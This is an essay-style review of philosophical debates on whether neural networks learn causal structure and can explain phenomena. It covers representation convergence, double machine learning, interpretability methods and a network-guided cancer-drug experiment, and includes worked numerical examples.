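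It can be hard to tell whether a network has learned an accidental correlation or a real pattern that people don't notice. Adding a little carefully chosen noise to a picture of a panda, too faint for people to notice, made one network classify it confidently as a gibbon. This suggests the network was relying on something other than what people see in a panda. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks are vulnerable to such noise because they respond to features that predict well across a wide range of data but are easily disrupted by small changes. A feature that looks like nonsense to people may therefore be a real pattern. To find out whether it is, researchers have to test the network under conditions that would break an accidental correlation.

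A real and general feature need not be a cause. Changing whatever distinguishes men's eyes from women's in the photographs would not change a patient's sex. A network can therefore be an Actually Smart Hans without having found any new causes.

### Whether predictions say what exists

An ontology is an account of what kinds of things exist. The ontology of Newton's theory of gravity includes masses and the forces between them. Hooker and Hooker (2018) argue in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism* that machine learning offers "naked predictions", numbers with no ontology. They see this as a challenge to scientific realism, the view that successful science describes what the world is really like, including the parts nobody can observe. If naked predictions could do everything scientists need, there might be no reason to believe in the things that theories describe.

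Hooker and Hooker look for something that people can do with a model that has an ontology but can't do with naked predictions. Astronomers can apply what they know about gravity here to another solar system, but they could also train a network on data from that system. A theory states what is possible and what is necessary, but people can use a network's predictions without knowing either. Systems that suddenly switch to a different kind of behaviour may be an exception, because a computer's rounding errors could hide the switch. Hooker and Hooker don't consider this exception conclusive, and they defend realism mainly because people value understanding what exists for its own sake.

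Hooker and Hooker concede too much by assuming that good prediction also lets people control things, and that with enough data a network will predict as well as a true model. The three models from the section on observed data gave the same predictions, but changing X would affect Y in only one of them. Knowing the causal structure therefore has a practical use that predictions from observed data alone can't replace.

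*Ontology, neural networks, and the social sciences* makes the more limited claim that neural networks can rely on fewer questionable assumptions about what social groups and institutions are than common statistical models do, because researchers can let a network select which features of the data to represent. Social scientists disagree about what these groups and institutions are, and most of their models include such assumptions. A researcher using a neural network to predict unemployment, for example, might not have to decide in advance whether social classes exist or how many there are.

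But the article also argues that networks bring in assumptions through their inputs and architecture. The unemployment records would reflect somebody's decision about who counts as unemployed. A network that processed one person at a time would represent society as separate individuals, while one that processed a web of friendships would represent those ties as part of society too.

### How theory gets into a network

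Philosophers call scientific work theory-laden if it relies on theory about its subject. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, argue that building a machine learning model need not be theory-laden. They compare it with building the standard model of an epidemic, which divides people into the susceptible, the infected and the removed (those who have recovered or died). The equations of the epidemic model depend on theory, such as the assumption that recovered people are immune. By contrast, gradient descent works the same way whether the data are about cancer or the stock market.

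In a revised version, Termine and colleagues imagine an engineer who has trained a network to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The engineer could retrain it to find arthritis in knee scans without learning anything about knees. They call this kind of model-building "theory-indifferent". They accept that engineers sometimes use theory, as the developers of the protein-structure program AlphaFold did, but deny that it is necessary.

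Their critics think theory is unavoidable. Hansen and Quinon say researchers need it to generate the data, formulate the problem, evaluate the algorithm and even design the network. Termine and colleagues agree that theory affects the data. For instance, biologists classify the contents of their databases using biological terms, so a network trained on those databases takes in some biological theory. Termine and colleagues call this "theory-infection", and describe it as asymptomatic because engineers don't use the theory to build the model.

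Part of this dispute is about where model-building starts. Termine and colleagues count collecting and organising data as an earlier stage, usually done by other people, which makes it easier to call the rest theory-indifferent. But the theories that guide data collection can strongly affect what a network can learn about causes. If a hospital records only total cholesterol, no network trained on its records can separate the effects of HDL from those of LDL. A network that receives raw images or chemical readings has more freedom to form its own variables, although people still chose what to measure and what the network should predict.

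Theory also matters when scientists use a finished model. In their 2024 version, Termine and colleagues describe a program that sorted mutations by whether they cause cancer. To help biologists see what it had learned, its developers compared the results with the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do. Terms such as "growth" scored highly for the cancer-causing mutations, as biologists would expect. This kind of check can show that a model's results fit current biology. But if a model found a cause that biologists had no term for, the check could miss it or make the model look wrong.

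### The Platonic representation hypothesis

If networks with different designs and training data formed the same variables, that might suggest the variables reflect how the world is. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) claims that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from images or from text. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. On this view, images and sentences are like the shadows, and capable networks recover the reality that produces them.

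Huh and colleagues measured agreement between vision networks and language models using about a thousand captioned images. For each image, they listed the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly. They made the same kind of list for each caption using a language model, then counted how many items the two lists shared. Better language models agreed more closely with the vision networks. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks also agreed more with one another.

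The highest scores between vision networks and language models were about 0.16 out of 1, meaning fewer than two of the ten items matched. Chance would give about 0.01, so there was some real agreement. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences.

They explain convergence by the fact that images and text both record the same events. In an idealised case where each medium records every event exactly and without loss, two things occur together equally often in both. A network could represent how strongly a and b go together by

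log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

which is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. This number would be the same for images and for text, so networks that learned it would agree.

But this measure would not show what causes what, because the formula gives the same value if a and b change places. For X = 1 and Y = 1, it is log(0.45/0.25), or about 0.59, in all three models. Networks could therefore agree perfectly on this measure and still be unable to predict the effect of an intervention.

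Later tests have found stronger evidence for convergence among text models than for convergence between text and images. In 2025, Jha and colleagues translated one text model's representations into another's without any matched pairs of examples. This would be very hard if the two models organised sentences in unrelated ways.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. After they corrected for size, networks trained on images and on text still agreed about which items were neighbours, but most of the apparent agreement about the overall arrangement disappeared. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that agreement about neighbours also falls sharply when researchers compare millions of items instead of about a thousand. The remaining agreement is mostly about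 broad categories, and the trend towards closer agreement with vision networks doesn't seem to continue in newer language models.

### Agreement about the world or about the data

Even if networks agreed closely, they might do so because people had selected their data in similar ways. People both photograph and write about cows in fields, so networks trained on either photographs or text will tend to associate cows with grass. That association depends partly on where cows live and partly on what people choose to record. Similarly, two newspapers that print the same story don't provide independent evidence for it if both got it from one news agency.

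Shared data can also lead networks to agree on a false cause. Many nineteenth-century doctors believed that bad air from swamps caused malaria. Language models trained only on medical writing from that time would probably attribute malaria to bad air too. Networks trained on images of the places where people caught malaria would also associate the disease with swamps. Mosquitoes breed in swamps, so the association is real, but the networks' agreement would not reveal that mosquitoes carry the disease.

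Agreement between networks is therefore better evidence about the world when their data come from separate sources and people did not use the same theory to select the data. For example, one network might learn from blood chemistry at one hospital and another from scans of arteries at a different hospital. If both picked out the same new group of high-risk patients, this would be fairly good evidence that the group was real. To show that the networks had found a cause, researchers would also need to test the networks' predictions about new treatments.

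### Causes that people have no word for

The network that learned from blood readings when doctors knew only about total cholesterol might have a variable that tracks LDL. Or it might only have a variable that tracks a harmless substance usually present in the blood when LDL is high.

Suppose the network receives new readings from patients who have each taken one of three drugs. The first two drugs both bring total cholesterol to medium, but the first leaves HDL high and the second leaves LDL high. The network correctly predicts a risk of 10 per cent for patients on the first drug and 80 per cent for patients on the second. The third drug removes only the harmless substance, and the network correctly predicts no change in risk. If the network kept getting such cases right, it would have information about a cause of heart disease that the doctors lacked. It would not matter that the doctors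 had no word for LDL, since LDL damaged arteries long before anyone named it.

Whether this information would count as knowledge depends on which of the earlier accounts of knowledge is right. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief would be hard to apply, because the standards require a state that marks sentences as true, and there is no sentence here. The network could meet Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge if a single mechanism produced all its answers about the drugs. Gillies would presumably deny that the network had causal knowledge, because nobody could yet connect its finding with the rest of medicine.

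A variable could also be much stranger than LDL. Hooker and Hooker suggest that a network trained on the movements of planets might represent gravity in a way that would take hundreds of pages to print. They ask whether a Martian who was comfortable using this representation would have an interpretable model. If the representation correctly predicted how planets would move after a collision or around a heavier sun, its length would be no reason to deny that it captured a cause.

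But the representation might be so long because it is a collection of separate rules for different cases. It would then probably fail in a new kind of solar system, and it might contain no single variable that corresponds to gravity. The orbit network that Vafa and colleagues tested looks more like this, since its outputs fitted a different formula for each sample of solar systems. To answer the triviality objection, researchers would also have to find the strange variable with a simple mapping and test it on new interventions.

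A network with accurate variables that are unfamiliar to people could have causal knowledge that people lack, on any account of knowledge that does not require the knower to put it into words or give reasons for it. The examples so far do not show this, because SciNet found quantities that physicists already knew about, and the network trained on photographs of eyes found features that predict a patient's sex but do not cause it.

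## What people can learn about causes from a trained network

People may be able to use a network to discover causes even if the network has no causal knowledge. Philosophers disagree about how well people need to understand the network to do this.

### Link uncertainty

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that people can use a model to understand something without understanding the model. In her view, the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon that people use it to explain.

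In 1971, the economist Thomas Schelling made a very simple model in which two kinds of coins on a checkerboard represented people of two races. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though every coin would have stayed in a mixed neighbourhood.

Schelling's model shows how mild preferences could produce segregation. It did not show why any real city was segregated, because racist institutions might have been the whole cause. About twenty years later, empirical studies provided some limited evidence that such preferences are among the actual causes. Sullivan's argument about networks builds on this case:

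1. People can learn about segregation from Schelling's model without knowing how a computer carries out its steps, or whether he used a computer at all. But to explain real segregation, they need evidence that the model's causes operate in real cities.
2. If people knew only a model's inputs and outputs, they could explain very little with it. Deep networks aren't as opaque as that, because developers know how they trained them and can roughly check which inputs matter.
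3. Some networks are equally opaque, but people can understand more with one than with another.
4. These networks differ in how much evidence connects them to what they are about.
5. So link uncertainty limits understanding more than opacity or complexity does.

She supports the third and fourth steps with three networks:

| Network | Evidence connecting it to the phenomenon | What people can explain with it |
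|---|---|---|
| One that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs | Strong, since doctors already judge moles by their appearance | Why a doctor should take a sample of a certain mole |
| Deep Patient, which predicts 78 diseases from medical records | Partial | How it is possible to predict so many diseases from records |
| One that predicts from dating-site photographs whether people identify as gay | Very weak, since it relied partly on grooming and on how people pose | Nothing about why sexual orientations differ |

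Deep Patient did badly at predicting diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had a test is a poor sign of who will develop the disease. For other diseases, the network had probably been relying partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. Sullivan thinks that clinical trials and long-term studies of the patterns it found could reduce the link uncertainty, and that doctors could then use the network to explain why people fall ill.

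### Why opacity still matters

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart objects that people can lack an explanation even when link uncertainty is low. Researchers might have excellent evidence that a network tracks the correlations in its subject, but not know what its predictions are based on. To begin to understand why a patient has a disease, they would at least have to know which items in the patient's record were decisive for the prediction.

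A mole's appearance is a sign of cancer, not a cause of it, so a doctor can use the melanoma network to explain why she wants a biopsy but not why the patient has cancer.

Sullivan could reply that the evidence has to connect the model to actual causes, as it eventually did for Schelling's model. But opacity makes such evidence hard to get. Suppose the hospital's network relied on a common prescription that no doctor had connected with lung cancer. Researchers could run a trial only after finding out that the network relied on the prescription. Sullivan is right that looking inside the network would not be enough, since researchers could learn that it relies on stained fingers without learning whether stains cause cancer. To explain the disease, they need to know both what the network relies on and whether changing it would change the outcome.

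Neuroscientists face a similar question when they use networks as models of the brain. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that they must choose between accurate predictions and understanding. Her examples are models that infer arm movements from brain activity. One from 1986 is simple but inaccurate, while a network from 2012 predicts well but is opaque. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner reply that whether a model is easy to understand is a separate question from whether it helps people understand the brain. Researchers can analyse a network after training it and combine what they find with other experiments, so a complicated model may teach them more than a simple one. This is a good reply to the claim that there must be a trade-off, though it still requires somebody to do the analysis.

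### Networks as tools for causal inference

In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, Buijsman agrees with Sullivan's critics but thinks people can get causal explanations from networks in another way. He adopts Woodward's view that to explain something is to give a cause of it and a generalisation about what would have happened if things had been different. Researchers usually look for causes in observational data by settling on a causal graph and then estimating how strong each effect is. Networks can help with both steps.

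One way to learn a graph is to test which variables are independent of each other. In 2017, Sen and colleagues used a network to test whether X and Y are independent given Z. They reshuffled some of the real data so that X and Y had to be independent given Z, then trained the network to tell the reshuffled data from the rest. If it can't, X and Y are probably independent given Z in the real data too.

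Another way is to give each possible graph a score. In 2018, Kalainathan and colleagues trained many networks, each of which could generate a variable only from its causes in one candidate graph. Another network was trained to distinguish the generated data from real data, and the graph whose data were hardest to distinguish got the best score. In one test, this method found a true arrow in 54 of 100 runs and reversed it in 35. It also included the same false arrow in 95 runs, so it can be very consistent and still be wrong. As Buijsman points out, the method assumes that graphs closer to the truth get better scores, which isn't guaranteed.

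### Double machine learning

Once researchers have a graph, they can estimate the size of an effect by double machine learning, a method that Chernozhukov and colleagues developed. It uses two equations:

Y = θT + g(X) + E₁

T = m(X) + E₂

Here T is the treatment, Y is the outcome, and X stands for the other variables that affect them. E₁ and E₂ are chance terms, and θ is the effect to be estimated. The functions g and m can be complicated, which is why networks are useful.

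Suppose that a drug lowers blood pressure by 2 points per unit of the dose. Without the drug, younger patients would have a pressure of 120 and older patients 140. Doctors give older patients higher doses, but the dose also varies within each age group for reasons that have nothing to do with blood pressure. These are four typical patients:

| Patient | Dose | Pressure | Average dose at that age | Average pressure at that age | Dose minus average | Pressure minus average |
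|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 0 | 120 | 1 | 118 | −1 | +2 |
| Younger | 2 | 116 | 1 | 118 | +1 | −2 |
| Older | 4 | 132 | 5 | 130 | −1 | +2 |
| Older | 6 | 128 | 5 | 130 | +1 | −2 |

A straight line fitted to the doses and pressures rises by 2 points per unit, so the drug seems to raise blood pressure. Double machine learning avoids this mistake in three steps:

1. Train one network to predict the dose from age, and subtract its predictions from the actual doses.
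2. Train another to predict blood pressure from age alone, and subtract its predictions from the actual pressures.
3. Fit a line to what remains. Its slope is the sum of the products of the last two columns, divided by the sum of the squares of the dose column: −8/4 = −2.

The averages can be calculated by hand when there are only two age groups, but networks are useful when X contains hundreds of measurements that affect the dose in complicated ways. Researchers train the networks on some patients and do the subtraction for others. If a network had memorised a patient's dose, subtracting its prediction from the actual dose would give zero, leaving nothing to compare.

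Double machine learning also tolerates some errors. Suppose a single network underestimated the effect of age and predicted that older patients' pressure without the drug would be 138 instead of 140. If researchers subtracted its estimates for each age from the actual pressures and fitted the differences to the full dose, they would get an effect of about −1.6. In double machine learning, the second network might make a similar error and predict an average pressure of 128 for older patients instead of 130. The estimated effect would still be −2, because the older patients' differences from their average dose add up to zero. If the network for doses were also wrong, the errors would no longer cancel.

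In 2022, Cao and colleagues used double machine learning to study chemicals that people spray on oil spills to break them up. They began with a causal graph and estimated the effects in it. They found that the chemicals help bacteria degrade the oil in very salty water but hinder them in less salty water. Buijsman counts this as a causal explanation obtained with machine learning. However, the researchers had already specified in the graph which variables affect which, so the networks only estimated the sizes of the effects.

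### Confounders, colliders and wrong graphs

Double machine learning gives the right answer only if X contains the right variables. As with any analysis of observational data, a hidden common cause, or confounder, can make the estimate wrong.

Adjusting for every variable in the records can also give a wrong answer, because some variables are colliders, which both the treatment and the outcome affect. Suppose a clinic sees only people who take the drug or have high blood pressure, and sees all of them. Every clinic patient who doesn't take the drug then has high blood pressure, so the drug will look effective among clinic patients even if it does nothing. An analysis that adjusted for clinic visits would produce the same false effect.

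Buijsman also discusses a network that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, which predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. It predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care. Asthma led to this extra care, so the care is a step between asthma and survival, though Buijsman calls it a confounder. In that hospital, having asthma may really have lowered a patient's risk. But a doctor might send asthma patients home because of their low scores, depriving them of the care that had kept them alive.

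### Extracting equations from a predictive network

Most scientists use predictive networks that were not designed for causal inference. Buijsman suggests people could still use methods based on causal abstraction to extract a small set of structural equations from such a network. Wu and colleagues did something like this in 2023 with Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights. They told it to answer "yes" only if a price was within a certain range. Simple models with at most two intermediate variables matched its behaviour in 85 per cent of the tests.

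If a network's variables stood for carbon dioxide, sea ice and temperature, the extracted equations would also be a hypothesis about the climate. Buijsman expects many such hypotheses to be false. Equations extracted from the pneumonia network would represent asthma as protecting people, and equations from a climate network that violated the conservation of energy would violate it too. Better extraction would only make the equations describe the network's mistakes more accurately. He therefore treats extracted equations as a starting point for experiments.

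Buijsman is also sceptical of explanations from networks that imitate a physical theory. PkANN, for example, predicts how matter is distributed in the universe. Its developers trained it on the results of physical simulations, which it reproduces to within 1 per cent with much less computation. Cosmologists can use it to find which values of certain constants fit their observations. But Buijsman argues that the physics in the simulations, rather than the network, explains the distribution.

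### Beisbart's test

Beisbart considers what he calls the simple setting. A scientist has trained a network that predicts the weather well, without knowing much about how it works inside, and it correctly predicts a thunderstorm. He asks whether she now understands why the thunderstorm occurred. On his account, she would need:

- an explanation, without irrelevant information
- that is correct, at least in the main
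- that she accepts
- that she has good reason to accept
- and that she can use, for example to work out what would have happened in other conditions.

The network does supply an argument of a kind. Its premises are that the temperature, pressure and so on had certain values at the start, and that later values depend on them in the way the network's function specifies. Its conclusion is the forecast. Philosophers disagree about what turns an argument into an explanation, so Beisbart tests this one against several accounts:

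| What an explanation must contain | Whether the network's argument contains it |
|---|---|
| A law of nature | The function is not a known law. It might combine several laws, but the scientist can't tell. |
| Causes | Some of the inputs may be causes, but the argument does not identify them as causes. |
| A mechanism | The function might follow a mechanism in the atmosphere, but the weights do not describe one in terms the scientist can read. |
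| A pattern that unifies many phenomena | The network predicts only the weather, whereas the equations of fluid flow also apply to very different systems. |

Nobody can follow all the calculations in a conventional weather simulation, but its programmers know that it contains laws because they put the equations of fluid flow into it. Scientists who use an ordinary network don't know whether it contains an explanation, so they can't accept one or reason from it. They can run the network on other starting conditions to see what changes, but Beisbart doubts that this is enough, because they would have results without an explanation that connects them.

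Scientists know that some networks contain explanations. In 2023, Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of the planets and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had designed the connections between its parts to represent forces between bodies, and had built in Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart describes this as "explanation in, explanation out". Recovering the law was still an achievement, given that Vafa and colleagues' orbit network, which lacked this built-in physics, yielded only false formulas.

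He concludes that scientists in the simple setting usually lack an explanation but can learn more by running a network many times and comparing the results. Knüsel and Baumberger did this in 2020 with a random forest trained on climate data. The model reproduced the observed rise in global temperature when they included the warming effect of human emissions, but not when they left it out. If the model is accurate and nothing else that matters changed along with the emissions, the emissions are at least part of the cause. Researchers must already know a good deal about the climate to be sure of the second condition. They learn that one factor is a cause, but not how it works.

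Whether networks "provide understanding" therefore depends on whether the phrase means that a forecast comes with an explanation or that scientists can use the network to find parts of an explanation. Sullivan's optimism and her critics' doubts are mostly compatible once we separate these two claims.

### Explaining a network and explaining the world

Developers have many ways to find out which inputs a network relies on. One is to shuffle an input's values among the patients and measure the input's importance by how much the loss increases.

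Suppose a network's only input is whether each of the 10,000 people from the earlier example has stained fingers. At best, it will predict a risk of 8.8 per cent for people with stains and 1.6 per cent for the rest, with an average loss of 0.131. Shuffling the stain data among the people raises the loss to 0.154, so the stains are important to the network's predictions. But stains have no effect on anyone's health, so removing them from people's fingers would not prevent any cases.

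If the network is also given data on who smokes, the best predictions no longer depend on the stains, and the stains' importance score drops to zero. The patients and the effect of the stains haven't changed, so the score depends on what else is in the records. The score describes the network correctly in both cases, but it is a mistake to read it as a fact about the causes of cancer.

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish two reasons for analysing a network. An auditor wants to know how the network behaves, even on impossible inputs. A scientist wants to learn about the world and should ask only questions that the network could answer if it were perfect. They propose five steps for her:

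1. State the question mathematically.
2. Check that a perfect predictor, together with facts about how the inputs are distributed, would settle it.
3. Choose a calculation that gives the answer when applied to a perfect predictor, and nearly the right answer when applied to a good one.
4. Carry it out on realistic data.
5. Estimate the error due to the imperfect network and to the limited data.

Their example concerns pupils in Portuguese schools. A researcher wants to know what mathematics grade to expect from pupils with a given grade in Portuguese. She has a network m that predicts mathematics grades from all the recorded facts X about a pupil, including the Portuguese grade Xₚ. The answer is

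E[Y | Xₚ] = E[m(X) | Xₚ].

She averages the network's predictions over pupils who have that grade in Portuguese. She can't simply put the grade into every pupil's record, because this would create combinations of values that rarely occur. Her results are fairly certain for grades between 8 and 17 out of 20, but she has too few pupils outside that range.

This tells her how the grades are associated, but not whether extra lessons in Portuguese would improve anyone's mathematics. Freiesleben and colleagues allow a causal reading in some special cases:

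- The inputs do not affect one another or share causes, and they cause the outcome.
- The inputs include what is needed to remove confounding, as a causal graph would show.
- Researchers trained the network on data from interventions as well as observations, using a method that makes its predictions hold up when someone intervenes.

The network that takes both smoking and stains as inputs is an example of the second case. To find the effect of stains, the researcher enters "stained" in every record, leaves smoking unchanged and averages the predictions. The result is 3.25 per cent, the same as the rate calculated earlier for dyeing everybody's fingers. Entering "not stained" gives the same figure, so the calculation correctly shows that stains have no effect. It differs from the calculation for the grades because it answers a different question. The researcher can trust the result only because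 smoking is known to be the common cause.

### Whether explanations of networks are causal at all

Buijsman (2026) argues in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* that a network is a mathematical object, like a function, and not any particular computer that runs it. Its output follows from its input as a sum follows from the numbers added. He concludes that explanations of a network's outputs are mathematical and not causal.

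Such explanations can still show how the output depends on the input. For example, the hospital network's output would have been lower if it had received a record without stains. But mathematical dependence often runs both ways, and software can also calculate the smallest change in a record that would produce a given output. Buijsman therefore has to say why the input explains the output and not the reverse. He argues that any computer running the network must process the input before it can produce the output.

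One could object that he reintroduces causation, because this order belongs to the physical machine. He accepts that the machine has causes and effects but denies that people who ask for an explanation of a network are asking about its electrical charges. The dispute matters little to doctors, because something that causes the network's output does not necessarily cause cancer.

### A drug hypothesis from a network

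In October 2025, researchers at Yale and Google reported a laboratory test of a hypothesis they had taken from a network. The network, C2S-Scale, is a language model with 27 billion weights. They trained it on biological writing and on gene activity in single cells, written out as text.

The immune system finds many tumours by detecting fragments of protein, called antigens, that cells display on their surface. Some tumours display too few. The researchers wanted a drug that would increase antigen display only where the immune system was already sending a weak signal, in the form of a low level of the protein interferon. They used the network to predict the effects of more than 4,000 drugs on cells with and without this signal. Silmitasertib, which blocks the enzyme CK2, was one drug that stood out, because the network predicted a strong effect with the signal and almost none without it.

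The researchers then treated human cells of a type that was not in the training data. Silmitasertib alone had no effect on antigen display, and a low dose of interferon had a modest effect. Together they increased antigen display by about 50 per cent.

The researchers posed the question and chose to compare the two conditions. The network selected the drug and predicted that it would work only in combination. Some of this may have come from text in its training data, since biologists had already linked CK2 to the immune system, although the researchers found no earlier report of this effect of silmitasertib. The experiment provided the evidence that the drug makes a difference in these cells, because the researchers decided which cells received it. Neither the network nor the experiment showed how the drug works or whether it would help a patient. One success is also little evidence of how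 often the network's other predictions would be right.

The network saved time, and it also made a positive result more likely to be correct, because its candidates were more likely to work to begin with. Suppose that one drug in 100 has the desired effect, but one in five of the network's candidates does. Suppose also that an experiment detects a real effect 90 per cent of the time and gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time. After one positive result, the probability that the drug works is 82 per cent for the network's candidate and 15 per cent for a drug picked at random. After two independent positive results, the probabilities are 99 and 77 per cent. As laboratories repeat the experiment, the evidence depends less on the network, although without it they might never have tried the drug.
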